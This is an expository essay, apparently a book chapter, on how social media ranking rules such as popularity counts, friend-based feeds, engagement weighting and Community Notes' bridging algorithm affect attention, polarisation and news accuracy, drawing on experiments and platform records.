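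Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent listeners. They found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, while almost any result was possible for the rest. A popularity ranking of news might then be decent at keeping out the dullest articles and poor at ordering the others. But quality here means the participants' taste, and a news article, unlike a song, can be appealing and false. The experiment therefore probably makes popularity look like a better guide to accuracy than it is. The political variety of an article's audience may be a better one.

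*Leading the Herd astray* describes a later music market with 12,207 participants, in which the experimenters reversed the songs' true popularity and showed newcomers the false figures. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole. Likes bought in an article's first hour could presumably have a similar effect, adding to the problems that fake accounts already cause for platform-wide counts.

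A recent experiment suggests that people are no more careful about politics than about songs, at least when choosing what to click. For *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) recruited 370 Americans and asked each to pick one article from a list of ten on each of four topics: climate change, immigration, gender policies and vaccination. This gave 1,480 choices in total. The ten articles on a topic covered the same event from across the political spectrum and appeared in random order. For 204 of the participants, each article also showed numbers of likes and shares, which the researchers had assigned at random.

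The like counts were random, so they carried no information about the articles, but readers still clicked more on articles with higher counts. Articles with the lowest count got 7.2 per cent of the clicks and those with the highest got 21 per cent. Position mattered somewhat less, with 7.8 per cent for the bottom place and 17.8 per cent for the top. Like counts alone predicted clicks better than either position alone or the match between a reader's politics and an article's. The researchers had stretched the gaps between low and high counts to make them easy to notice, so the effect on a real feed could be smaller. Participants were also choosing among headlines about a single event, with little else to distinguish the articles.

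That last feature may explain why an earlier experiment came out differently. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's page of popular posts, rotating the same ten posts through different positions and hiding the vote and comment counts for some participants. Posts in places six to ten had about 40 per cent lower odds of attracting a reader than the same posts at the top. Neither the visibility of the counts nor their size made a significant difference. But the posts came from 36 communities on many different subjects, so people had other reasons to choose between them, and every post on a popular page has high counts.

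Only 27 of the 585 participants mentioned position as an influence. A platform that wanted independent votes could hide its like counts, as some critics of social media have urged, but it would gain little if it still used those counts to decide what people see first.

### How much popularity is too much

A platform may still have reason to rank by popularity. In *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018) built a simple model to find out when it helps. Users pick one at a time from 1,000 items, each with a quality between 0 and 1. With probability β, a user picks by popularity, and the chance of picking the item ranked r is proportional to 1/r^α. Otherwise the user picks by quality, and the chance of picking an item is proportional to its quality.

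The exponent α describes how strongly users' attention is concentrated at the top of the list. At α = 1 the first item is ten times as likely to be picked as the tenth, and at α = 3 it is a thousand times as likely. For each combination of α and β, Ciampaglia and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 100 million picks each and recorded the average quality of the items users chose. The average was 0.67 when users chose purely by quality and 0.5, no better than picking at random, when they chose purely by popularity.

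Between those extremes, the effect of popularity depended on α. When users could easily look far down the list (α below 1), any weight on popularity lowered quality, because it only added noise to choices that users already made well. When users saw little beyond the top few items (α = 3), popularity also tended to lower quality, because items with a lucky early lead kept it. Some popularity improved quality only around α = 1, where the best share was about 30 per cent. At that value of α, likes gave users useful information about items they would not otherwise have reached, and users still explored enough to correct early mistakes.

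Ciampaglia and colleagues suggest that a platform could estimate α from how engagement falls with position in its feed. The news-selection experiment allows a rough estimate. If the top article gets 17.8 per cent of clicks and the tenth gets 7.8 per cent, the ratio is 2.3 and α is about 0.36, well inside the range where popularity only does harm. But D'Ignazi and colleagues gave participants only ten headlines and a task to complete. The first post's fourfold advantage on the Bluesky feed of research papers would put α closer to 1, and it may well be higher for people scrolling through thousands of posts on a phone. So the amount of popularity that helps probably differs from feed to feed, and a platform would have to measure it. The model also defines quality as what people would pick if they couldn't see what was popular, so, like the music experiment, it doesn't take truth into account.

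### Friends' votes on a common front page

The news-voting site Digg mixed the two approaches. Its users submitted links and voted for the ones they liked. New submissions went into a long queue that few people read, and those with enough votes moved to a front page that everyone saw. This could happen very quickly. When Donald Rumsfeld resigned after the 2006 US elections, the story reached the front page within three minutes of submission and 20 minutes before Google News carried it, according to Lerman (2008), in *Social Information Processing in Social News Aggregation*.

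Digg also let users list others as friends and see what those friends had submitted or voted for. Lerman, in *Social Networks and Social Information Filtering on Digg*, followed the 2,858 stories that users submitted to the site's technology section over about a day in May 2006. Only 98 reached the front page, and slightly more than half of those came from 14 of the site's 25 top-ranked users. Yet the top users' stories averaged about 600 final votes, against roughly 1,050 for stories from low-ranked users. The top users evidently succeeded because their many followers saw their submissions early and voted for them, not because they found the most interesting news. Lerman also checked the first 25 votes on 195 front-page stories and found the submitter's followers among the voters far more often than chance would explain.

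With the values she chose for her mathematical model of the site, a story needs 40 votes to reach the front page. A story that relies on the queue alone can collect at most about 42 × r + 1 votes, where r is the share of viewers who would vote for it. A story that 90 per cent of viewers would vote for therefore stops at about 39 votes and disappears if nobody follows its submitter. But a story that only 10 per cent would vote for reaches the front page if its submitter has 400 followers, since a tenth of 400 is already 40.

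Lerman called the possible result a "tyranny of the minority", in which most of the front page comes from the users with the most active networks. She thought Digg already showed signs of it, but added that these users also did much of the work of finding stories that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Simulations by Braha and de Aguiar suggest a similar risk. The simulated voters have no information of their own and repeatedly copy or oppose the people they are connected to, while a few committed leaders never change their minds. When a few highly connected people dominate the network, votes move together more and the majority is right less often than when people hear mainly from their neighbours.

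In September 2006 other Digg users accused a "cabal" of top users of automatically voting for each other's stories. Digg changed its rule to consider how diverse a story's voters were, so forty votes from one circle of friends counted for less than forty from unconnected people. By early November half of the front-page stories came from the top 300 users, whereas half had previously come from the top 25. The gap in votes also narrowed, with stories by higher-ranked users getting about 960 votes and the others about 1,270. Lerman warned that the new rule might discourage people from making friends on the site, because friends' votes would count for less.

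*Analysis of Social Voting Patterns on Digg* (Lerman and Galstyan, 2008) found that friends' votes, which Digg was discounting, could help predict a story's popularity. In about 200 front-page stories from June 2006, the more of the first six to ten votes came from followers of the submitter or of earlier voters, the fewer votes the story ended up with. Early votes from unconnected people were a sign of wide appeal. Lerman and Galstyan tested a prediction rule based on this pattern on 48 stories by top users, and it correctly classified 36 as popular or unpopular. But only five of the 48 became popular, so guessing "unpopular" every time would have got 43 right. The rule did better on the 14 stories that Digg itself had promoted. Five of those became popular, and the rule picked out seven, including four of the five. The samples are tiny, but the idea that agreement between unconnected people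 is better evidence of wide appeal than agreement within a circle is consistent with the fact that correlated votes provide less independent information.

Lerman proposed giving each user a personal front page, based on what that user's friends read and liked. She argued that this would free people from the "tyranny of the majority" of a single common page. It would also reduce the effect of bloc voting. On a common page, the votes of 400 loyal followers put a dull story in front of everybody, including people who don't follow its submitter. On personal pages, the same votes affect only the followers' own networks, where the story may be welcome. Personal pages don't improve the friends' judgement, and eleven friends who all trust one newsletter will still make the same mistake, but it will affect only the pages of people who chose them as friends.

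Lerman noted that ranking news by a user's social network works only if the network reflects the user's tastes. Some users collected contacts for their own sake or accepted every request, and on the photo site Flickr she had seen people with more than 10,000 contacts. A personal page that gave each of those contacts an equal vote would differ little from a popularity ranking.

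## The objection that interaction-based ranking builds echo chambers

Critics of interaction-based ranking worry that a user's network can match their tastes so closely that the feed shows little outside those tastes, whereas Lerman was concerned about networks that don't match their owners' tastes. The critics also expect the problem to grow, because the system counts likes from a feed it has already sorted.

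### How the loop works

People follow and like others who agree with them. The ranking moves up the contacts whose posts they like most. People then click and like more of what they see near the top, and those new likes raise the same contacts' scores.

Suppose Marta has liked six of Ben's posts and five of Carla's, and enjoys both equally. The system ranks Ben first. Each month she likes eight posts by the friend ranked first and two by the other, roughly the fourfold advantage that Greenwood and Garg measured for the top place on their Bluesky feed. After a year Ben has 102 likes and Carla has 29, although Marta still enjoys both equally. Polidoxa's prototype would stop the gap from growing by ignoring interactions more than a year old, but it would still count 96 likes for Ben and 24 for Carla.

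This example is not political, but the loop enlarges any initial lead, and homophily makes it likely that the lead belongs to someone who agrees with the user. If Marta is slightly more likely to like posts in favour of the road closure, Ben the cyclist comes to rank above a friend who drives to work. X lowers the score of a second post by the same author, which limits Ben's share of the feed, but other cyclists can fill the rest.

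### Leaving views out and teaching distrust

The loop can put someone in an epistemic bubble without anyone intending it. If Marta reads the top twenty posts and the shopkeepers' interview is sixtieth, she won't see it. Homophily and the ranking rule can cause that as soon as she has a history of likes. Her later clicks make the gap last, because she can't like an article she never sees.

The loop can help to spread the distrust of outsiders that Nguyen's echo chambers also require, though it doesn't create that distrust. If an organiser of the drivers' group posts that the city newspaper takes bribes, members may reply in anger, and a system that ranks posts higher when they get replies will show the accusation to more of them.

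Researchers often use "echo chamber" more loosely. The 2025 survey *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* treats the feedback between user behaviour and ranking as a core cause of echo chambers, by which it means groups of people with similar politics. Such groups are closer to bubbles. The survey also describes how ranking by engagement promotes posts that provoke outrage or fear, or that affirm the reader's own group, and some of those posts may well encourage distrust.

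### A ranking rule with two settings

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues tested the loop with a simple ranking rule, first in simulation and then on people. D'Ignazi also led the experiment on headlines with random like counts.

Under the rule, the left, the centre and the right each have their own list of the same articles, with separate scores. A click on an article raises its score in the reader's camp's list by 1, or by 1 + η (eta) if the reader also likes or shares it. In the other camps' lists, the score rises by the same points multiplied by 1 − λ (lambda). At λ = 0, everyone's clicks count equally and all camps see the same order. At λ = 1, each camp's list ignores everyone outside the camp.

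To see what the settings do, suppose Marta's city has only two camps, for and against the road closure. The cycling blog's article gets 20 clicks, all from supporters of the closure, and 10 of those readers also like it. The newspaper's report gets 40 clicks from each camp and no likes. The scores are:

| Setting | Blog, supporters' list | Newspaper, supporters' list | Blog, opponents' list | Newspaper, opponents' list |
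|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, η = 0 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| λ = 1, η = 0 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| λ = 0, η = 100 | 1,020 | 80 | 1,020 | 80 |
| λ = 1, η = 100 | 1,020 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The 1,020 consists of 10 points for the ten plain clicks and 101 points for each of the ten clicks with a like.

When the system ignores the other camp but gives likes no extra weight, the newspaper stays at the top of both lists with half its former score. When it gives likes extra weight but counts both camps, ten enthusiastic supporters put the blog at the top of both camps' lists. With both settings on, supporters see the blog first and opponents see it last. If opponents had an equally popular article of their own, each camp would see its own article first and the newspaper below it.

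The settings also reinforce each other. With a common list, the blog overtakes the newspaper only if η exceeds 6. With separate lists, the blog overtakes it among supporters once η exceeds 2, because the newspaper has lost the opponents' 40 clicks. A third, neutral camp that gave the newspaper another 40 clicks would raise the common-list threshold to 10 but leave the supporters' threshold at 2.

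### How 432 readers behaved

Whether a real list would tip this way depends on who clicks and who likes. To find out, D'Ignazi and colleagues recruited 432 US residents in May and June 2025, balanced by gender and party. The topics and ten-article lists followed the pattern of the experiment with random like counts, with two articles from each of five political positions. Participants first reported their position on each topic, from strongly left to strongly right. After clicking an article, they said whether they would like or share it on social media.

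Participants were 1.09 times as likely to click on an article as on the same article one place lower. In a list of ten, that makes the top article about 2.2 times as likely to get a click as the bottom one, close to the 2.3 in the experiment with random like counts. Participants also chose articles from their own position more often than the 20 per cent expected from random choice, about one and a half times as often for those with strong views and about twice as often for centrists.

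The most important result for η was that people with strong views liked or shared more. About 50 per cent of those on the strong left and 47 per cent of those on the strong right liked or shared after clicking, compared with 30 to 40 per cent of everyone else. A ranking that gives extra points for likes therefore gives more weight to people with strong views. Many participants who called themselves moderate in general took a strong position on one of the four topics, so the people with strong views weren't always committed partisans.

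D'Ignazi and colleagues put these measurements into the model and ran it 1,000 times for each combination of λ and η, with 250 simulated readers per run. They tracked extremism (the average distance of clicked articles from the centre) and polarisation (the gap between the average article clicked on the right and on the left). Both rose steadily as either setting increased. Separating the camps had the stronger effect, and on all four topics it alone produced more polarisation than rewarding likes alone. Separation alone changed little in the road example because the newspaper got twice as many clicks as the blog even among supporters, whereas the simulated camps differed more in what they clicked on.

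### What happened when the ranking responded to readers

In the second experiment, 1,534 people did the same tasks, but each click and like changed the list that later participants saw. Half of the lists used λ = 0 and η = 0, and the other half used λ = 1 and η = 100. Each combination of setting and topic had three separate lists, which started in random order and were each shown to about 250 participants. The lists appeared to participants simply as search results.

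Under the second setting, participants on the left and right clicked about 20 per cent more on extreme articles from their own side, and centrist articles lost 15 to 20 per cent of their clicks. Participants in the centre showed no significant change. The average places of the articles, where 1 is the top, show why:

| List | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
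|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (λ = 0, η = 0) | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Left (λ = 1, η = 100) | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Centre (λ = 1, η = 100) | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Right (λ = 1, η = 100) | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

The common list, which counted only clicks, favoured centrist articles, presumably because people on both sides were willing to read them. With separate lists for the left, centre and right, and with likes rewarded, centrist articles stayed first only among centrists. On the left they fell just behind moderate left articles, and on the right they dropped to the middle of the list while extreme articles rose to the top. The researchers counted an outlet as "extreme" if the site Ground News rates it left, right, far left or far right, and participants often judged articles from these outlets to be moderate.

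Extremism rose on all four topics, significantly on all but climate change, and polarisation rose on all but gender policies. The experiment had only three lists per topic and setting, too few for a test that treats each list as one observation. The significance tests instead treat each click as one observation. The pattern held when D'Ignazi and colleagues grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50, but clicks on the same list still influence each other. It is reassuring that the simulation closely matched the experiment, with a correlation of 0.88 across topics and settings.

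Because the experiment changed both settings at once, it can't show how much of the effect comes from separating the camps and how much from rewarding likes. Only the simulation distinguishes the two effects. D'Ignazi and colleagues say that two more groups, each with one setting changed, would settle the question. The experiment also used the most extreme values in the simulated range. According to the simulation, a platform that partly discounted the other side and gave likes a modest bonus would get a smaller shift in the same direction.

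The study is also a loose test of network-based ranking. Its rule pools everyone on the left into one camp, whereas Marta's feed depends on four friends. Her friends may be more alike than a national camp, or one of them may drive to work and disagree with the rest. Each participant also clicked only once per topic, so clicks changed the lists that later readers saw. Nobody's list adapted to their own earlier likes, as Marta's would under an interaction signal.

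*Segregation Before Polarization* (2026) fills part of this gap with a simulated network in which users can change their connections. Reposting made entrenched groups more likely. Recommendations based on users' opinions could produce slightly tighter groups than recommendations based on network structure, even though only the latter were designed to produce tight groups. Tightness was measured by the number of triangles, which are sets of three users who are all connected to each other. This measure shows how closely knit a group is but not whether its members distrust outsiders.

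D'Ignazi and colleagues measured clicks rather than beliefs, and they do not claim that anyone's opinions changed. They suspect that the mechanism is stronger on real platforms, where people can also comment and can react more than once. But it could be weaker there, because participants had to choose one of ten political articles on the same event, while platform users can skip politics altogether.

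### Engagement against accuracy

The model behind this experiment comes from *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026), which also examines how rewarding likes affects accuracy. In the model, a question has a true answer on a scale, such as how much good a vaccine does. Each person has a rough idea of the answer. Most of these ideas are near the truth, a few are far from it in either direction, and the articles are spread similarly. People mostly click on articles from their own side of the middle, and more often on those ranked near the top. They like an article only if it is close to their own view.

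The crucial assumption is that people far from the middle are more likely to like anything at all. In the simplest version of the formula, someone exactly in the middle never likes an article, someone one standard deviation away is willing to do so 39 per cent of the time, and someone two standard deviations away 86 per cent of the time. In the long run, the clicks that articles at a given point on the scale receive are roughly proportional to:

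(1 + η × likes per click) × number of articles at that point

Suppose 5 per cent of the readers of an accurate article like it, and 25 per cent of the readers of an extreme one. At η = 0, the likes have no effect. At η = 100, the accurate article has a weight of 6 and the extreme one a weight of 26. Extreme articles are rarer, but that weight can still bring them most of the clicks. Germano and colleagues call this crowding out the truth. In their simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance of clicked articles from the truth from 2.4 to 3.6, and the gap between what the two sides read from 1.8 to 2.8.

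Total engagement rose too, because people with strong views found more that they wanted to like. A platform that earns money from engagement therefore wants a high η, while a public that wants accurate news is better off with a low one. Germano and colleagues propose taxing the platform for each like or share to bring these interests closer together. They argue that with this tax, governments would not have to decide which articles are false.

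In this model, personalisation that separates the two sides increases engagement and polarisation but hardly changes average accuracy, because each side mostly swaps errors in one direction for errors in the other. This suggests that a friend-based feed could divide readers without misinforming them more than a common feed would, as long as it doesn't also reward likes heavily.

The model favours the middle by design, because most people start near the truth and errors lie at the edges. Germano and colleagues also examined what happens when the truth lies far from the midpoint readers use to sort articles into sides. Many people with supposedly extreme views are then right, and rewarding their likes brings readers closer to the truth. The conclusion also reverses if people with strong views don't like more often than others. Raising η to 100 then reduced the average distance from the truth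 from 2.4 to 1.7. They think this assumption about likes fits sport, entertainment and product reviews better than politics. A platform that used the same ranking rule for everything could therefore improve what users learn about restaurants while misleading them about council votes.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook made a change that resembles both settings at once. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) announced that the feed would favour posts from friends and family over public content, and would rank posts higher if people were likely to discuss them with friends. The company called such exchanges "meaningful social interactions". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on the site but to value that time more. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal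 article based on internal documents, reported that the company was also worried because comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017.

Facebook measured its success by assigning points to interactions. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a substantial comment, message or reshare earned 30. CNN reports that the company could multiply the total by 0.5 if the two people only shared a group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. The discount for strangers works like a λ of 0.7, except that it depends on friendship instead of politics. The gap between the points for a like and a comment mattered more, however. A substantial comment from a stranger earned 9 points, as much as nine likes from friends, so a post that strangers argued about could easily outscore one that friends only liked.

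Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts, citing one about white people that had drawn 16,000 comments, many from readers arguing about race. BuzzFeed had lost 13 per cent of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so it had a commercial interest in criticising the ranking. But Facebook's own researchers reported similar complaints from political parties in Europe, Taiwan and India. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised its share of negative posts from half to 80 per cent. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that found more articles on divisive subjects such as abortion and guns after the change, with the angry emoji dominating many pages.

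### Survey evidence from Italy and the United States

These reports concern what people posted and saw. Germano and colleagues looked for an effect on readers' politics by comparing groups that the change should have affected to different degrees. In Italy they used opinion polls by the company Ipsos from June 2017 to June 2018. They compared people who named the internet as a main source for forming political opinions with people who didn't, before and after January 2018. For the United States they used six Pew Research Center surveys from 2016 to 2019 and compared Facebook users with users of other social media. The figures below come from their strictest calculations:

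| Survey | Outcome | Level before the change | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Share holding a non-moderate position | 36% | +4.6 percentage points | 1.7 |
| Italy | Index of affective polarisation | 1.21 | +0.067 | 0.030 |
| United States | Share very liberal or very conservative | 19% | +7.2 percentage points | 3.4 |

Affective polarisation means liking one's own party's supporters and disliking the other side's. The Italian effect on it is about 0.12 of a standard deviation. The article's text gives 0.9, which is inconsistent with its own table. The index is an indirect measure of hostility because it is based on how likely respondents say they are to vote for each party. Someone who has firmly chosen a party scores high even if they feel no hostility towards the others.

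The two effects on political position are not small for a change to a ranking formula. But people choose whether to get their politics from the internet, and those who do may differ from those who don't in ways that matter more than Facebook's formula. Italy held a general election in March 2018. If the campaign drew people with strong opinions online, or affected internet users more than television viewers, the gap between the two groups would have widened without any change by Facebook. When Germano and colleagues left out January to March 2018 and extended the calculation to December, the effect was 5.0 points. This rules out a shift that ended with the campaign, but the campaign could still have caused a lasting one. The Italian polls also didn't ask about Facebook, so the study uses internet use as a proxy, on the grounds that about 60 per cent of Italians were on Facebook at the time.

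The American comparison identifies Facebook users directly, but its timing is less precise. The surveys came at irregular intervals, with only three before the change, which makes it hard to check whether Facebook users and users of other platforms were already following different trends. Facebook users also started about 5 points less likely to hold a strong position, after adjusting for age, income and other characteristics, so part of the rise could be that gap closing for unrelated reasons. When Germano and colleagues used only surveys from 2017 and 2018, the estimate was similar, at 7.8 points, but its standard error rose to 4.8, so it could be due to chance.

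Randomised trials on Facebook around the 2020 US election found no significant shift in attitudes. Germano and colleagues suggest that three months was too short, and that changing a few users' feeds does not show what happens when everyone's feed changes. This is plausible, since the effect in Italy became significant only from the third month after the change, but Italy's election could also explain that delay.

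### Friends or reshares

Neither survey can show which part of the 2018 change was responsible, but Facebook's internal documents help. According to a memo described by Hagey and Horwitz, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than material from distant acquaintances, but the harm from giving extra weight to reshares and comments was greater than this benefit. Other memos reported that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. These findings fit the model's prediction that rewarding likes and shares harms accuracy while personalisation mostly doesn't, although the memos tracked false and toxic posts, not political separation.

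The data scientists particularly blamed a part of the formula that ranked a post higher if the system predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would share or comment on it. By then the post might have spread far beyond anyone the reader knew. Early tests showed that weakening this part for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When the team proposed going further, Zuckerberg said he didn't want to if it reduced interactions, according to an internal memo.

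Facebook's spokesman replied to the article that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before the site existed. In August 2021 the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political posts. According to an undated description by Meta, Facebook's parent company, the feed still collects posts from friends, groups and pages, and uses thousands of signals, including the user's likes, shares and comments, to predict which posts will interest the user most.

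## The case for counting support from people who usually disagree

Neither network-based ranking nor popularity ranking accounts for whether an article's endorsers usually agree with each other. Digg took a step towards this in 2006 with its rule on voter diversity, and some researchers and platforms have since gone further. They think a like from someone who usually disagrees with an article's other supporters should count for more than one from someone who always agrees with them.

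Suppose Ben supports the road closure. He likes 90 per cent of the good articles in favour of it, but also 80 per cent of the bad ones. Hana, a shopkeeper who opposes it, likes 30 per cent of the good ones and 5 per cent of the bad. If half of these articles are good, a like from Ben raises the chance that an article is good from 50 to 53 per cent, while a like from Hana raises it to 86 per cent. It would take likes from about fifteen people with Ben's habits to match hers, even if they all judged independently.

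### Websites with mixed audiences

Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues (2022), in *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking*, tested a version of this idea on whole websites. They used the browsing records of 6,890 Americans from 2016 to 2019 and each person's political position on a scale from 1 (strong Democrat) to 7 (strong Republican). To measure reliability, they used NewsGuard's scores out of 100 for 3,765 websites. NewsGuard is a company whose journalists check sites for qualities such as accountability and financial transparency.

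Bhadani and colleagues found that the correlation between a site's number of visitors and its reliability was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Reliability was better predicted by audience diversity, which they measured by variance, the average squared distance between each visitor's position and the audience's mean. Nieman Lab's *How can you judge the quality of a news outlet?* (2022) gives an example of two sites with five visitors each, placed on a ten-point scale. One site's visitors are at 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10, and the other's are at 5, 5, 6, 5 and 6. Both audiences average 5.4, but their variances are 8.24 and 0.24.

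Variance in the audience's political position correlated with reliability at 0.32, or 0.38 after allowing for the audience's average position. A site with one standard deviation more diversity scored 6.7 points higher on average. The difference was 13.1 points among sites with mostly Republican audiences but only 2.8 among those with mostly Democratic ones. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in scores, so there will be many exceptions. A site that only moderates read, like the second one in the example, counts as undiverse however reliable it is.

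Bhadani and colleagues then added diversity to collaborative filtering, a standard method that predicts how much someone will visit a site from the habits of the ten most similar people who visited it:

New score = predicted score + 1 / (1 + e^(4.25 − diversity))

The average site has a diversity of 4.25 and gets a bonus of 0.5. A site with a diversity of 6.25 gets 0.88, and one with 2.25 gets 0.12.

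Bhadani and colleagues tested the bonus by setting aside 30 per cent of the sites each person had visited and ranking them with and without it. The list ranked with the bonus was significantly more trustworthy than the one ranked without it or by popularity alone, and also more trustworthy than a ranking by the person's own visits. Without the bonus, the top of the list was less trustworthy than under the popularity ranking. They plot the gain from the bonus for lists of up to 28 sites but give no single figure for it. The gain was largest for people with the most one-sided reading and for those who visited the least reliable sites.

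The bonus made predictions of which sites people visited slightly less accurate, though the loss was statistically significant only for short lists. Short lists matter on a phone, where people may look at only the first few items. The test only reordered sites that people had visited anyway, so it can't show whether they would open an unfamiliar one or be glad they did.

Visiting a site is also different from approving of it. The columnist's attack on the road plan drew 90,000 reactions, and if half of them came from furious cyclists, its audience would look diverse. An attacker could also make an audience look diverse by using fake accounts that visit sites from across the spectrum, as Bhadani and colleagues acknowledge. It would be better to know whether people whose past judgements differ think an item is good.

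### How Community Notes finds agreement

X collects judgements of this kind through Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch. Contributors write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note under the post only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, a method called bridging-based ranking. Meta adopted X's published algorithm for its own platforms in 2025. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, a contributor must submit ten ratings before any of them count.

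Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes the current version of X's formula. The system records the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts each one as a sum:

Predicted rating = general average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The system infers viewpoints from the ratings, without anyone labelling raters as left or right. It adjusts all these numbers until the predictions fit the real ratings as closely as possible, and raters who judge the same notes alike end up with similar viewpoints. If a rater and a note have viewpoints on the same side of zero, the last term is positive and the system predicts approval. The note's helpfulness accounts for the approval that viewpoints can't explain. The fitting also penalises large values, five times as heavily for helpfulness as for viewpoints, so when both could explain the same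 approval, the system attributes most of it to viewpoint.

For a note to count as helpful, X's main model requires a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, along with some further conditions. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note with a helpfulness score below −0.08 counts as not helpful. Notes in between are labeled "Needs More Ratings".

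Suppose someone posts that the council has closed Marta's road for good. One note replies that only selfish drivers object to the closure. Another links to the minutes, which show that the council approved a six-month trial. Forty people rate each note, and 36 of them choose "helpful". For the first note, those 36 are all supporters of the closure, and the four who reject it are all opponents. For the second, 20 people from each side rate it and 18 on each side find it helpful. If supporters have a viewpoint of +1 and opponents −1, the general average is 0.4 and everyone is equally generous, the results are:

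| Note | Average rating | Helpfulness | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Selfish drivers" | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Council minutes | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0 |
| "Selfish drivers", after 10 more supporters rate it helpful | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| "Selfish drivers", after 10 opponents rate it helpful instead | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

A plain average can't distinguish the first two notes, but X would show only the one about the minutes. If ten more supporters approved of the first note, its score wouldn't rise, because the note's viewpoint already predicts their approval, but approval from ten opponents would bring the score close to the threshold.

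The note about the minutes only just passes. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on helpfulness works like adding about nine imaginary ratings that show no support. With 20 ratings in the same proportions, the note would score 0.35 and have to wait, since it needs about 36 ratings to pass. An extra "helpful" rating can even lower a note's score if it comes from someone whose approval the system already expected, because it adds almost no unexplained support but still increases the number of ratings over which the system averages that support.

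The system recalculates the scores every hour, and a note's status can change for two weeks after submission. In late 2025, X added a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

### Few notes appear, and they appear late

According to Laprevotte, X shows about 9 per cent of the notes people write, on average 26 hours after the post. Meta shows about 6 per cent. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) puts the median time from writing a note to its being rated helpful at 6.2 hours and the mean at 21.7, which suggests that a minority of very slow notes raises the average. These times don't include the wait for someone to write the note. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) gives a median of 10.4 hours before the first note and another 7.2 before a verdict. Laprevotte cites research showing that notes have tended to appear after about 80 per cent of a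 post's engagement is over.

Raters are not keeping up with the growing number of notes. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that contributors submitted 59 per cent more notes in the first half of 2026 than in the previous half-year, while ratings per note fell by 35 per cent. X has allowed AI systems to write notes since July 2025, but only people rate them.

Many unpublished notes should stay unpublished, but probably not all. Laprevotte found that, among notes that failed only the main model's helpfulness condition, about a third had strong enough average support but too few ratings. He proposes publishing a note once its evidence from both sides is at least as strong as that behind five notes X has already published. On 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule would have added 35,945 to the 91,670 that X showed. When X asked randomly selected users about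 notes, 85.8 per cent of their verdicts on the added notes were favourable, against 86.5 per cent for the notes that X published but his rule would not have. The rule would also weaken protection against manipulation. In his simulations, five established accounts working together could get 17.7 per cent of their chosen notes published, up from 4 per cent.

### The most contested topics get the fewest notes

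Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed 2.33 million notes with at least five ratings. X had published 27.2 per cent of the notes about scams, but only 9 per cent of those about COVID and vaccines, 7.4 per cent about elections, 6.7 per cent about immigration and 6.3 per cent about Israel and Gaza. This is partly a result of the design, since people on opposite sides often can't agree on what counts as misleading. But it means readers get the least help on the topics where they are most likely to meet a slanted claim.

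Publishing a note can also divide its raters. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, found that 30.2 per cent of the notes X displayed up to mid-2024 later disappeared, and that notes on health and politics disappeared more often. Once a note appeared, contributors with views similar to its author's rated it up and those with different views rated it down.

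Some users organise to vote notes down. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note refuting a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note gained "helpful" status in about three hours. The account that had posted the claim then asked its roughly 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and about a day later the note lost that status. Nobody can be sure that the appeal caused this, but the reporters found at least twenty similar appeals. Laprevotte's simulations suggest that under X's current rule, a single established account could suppress 24.4 per cent of the notes it targeted.

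A missing note also affects how accurate a post seems. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made the false headlines without warnings look more accurate.

### Bland agreement and unpopular truths

Notes about scams do well in this system because nobody defends scams. When Andreou and Sirivianos compared the vocabulary of published notes, "scam", "giveaway" and "airdrop" (a handout of cryptocurrency) stood out in notes with support from both sides. A news feed that ranked articles this way could fill up with fraud warnings and stories about rescued dogs, which would be little use to someone trying to understand a council vote.

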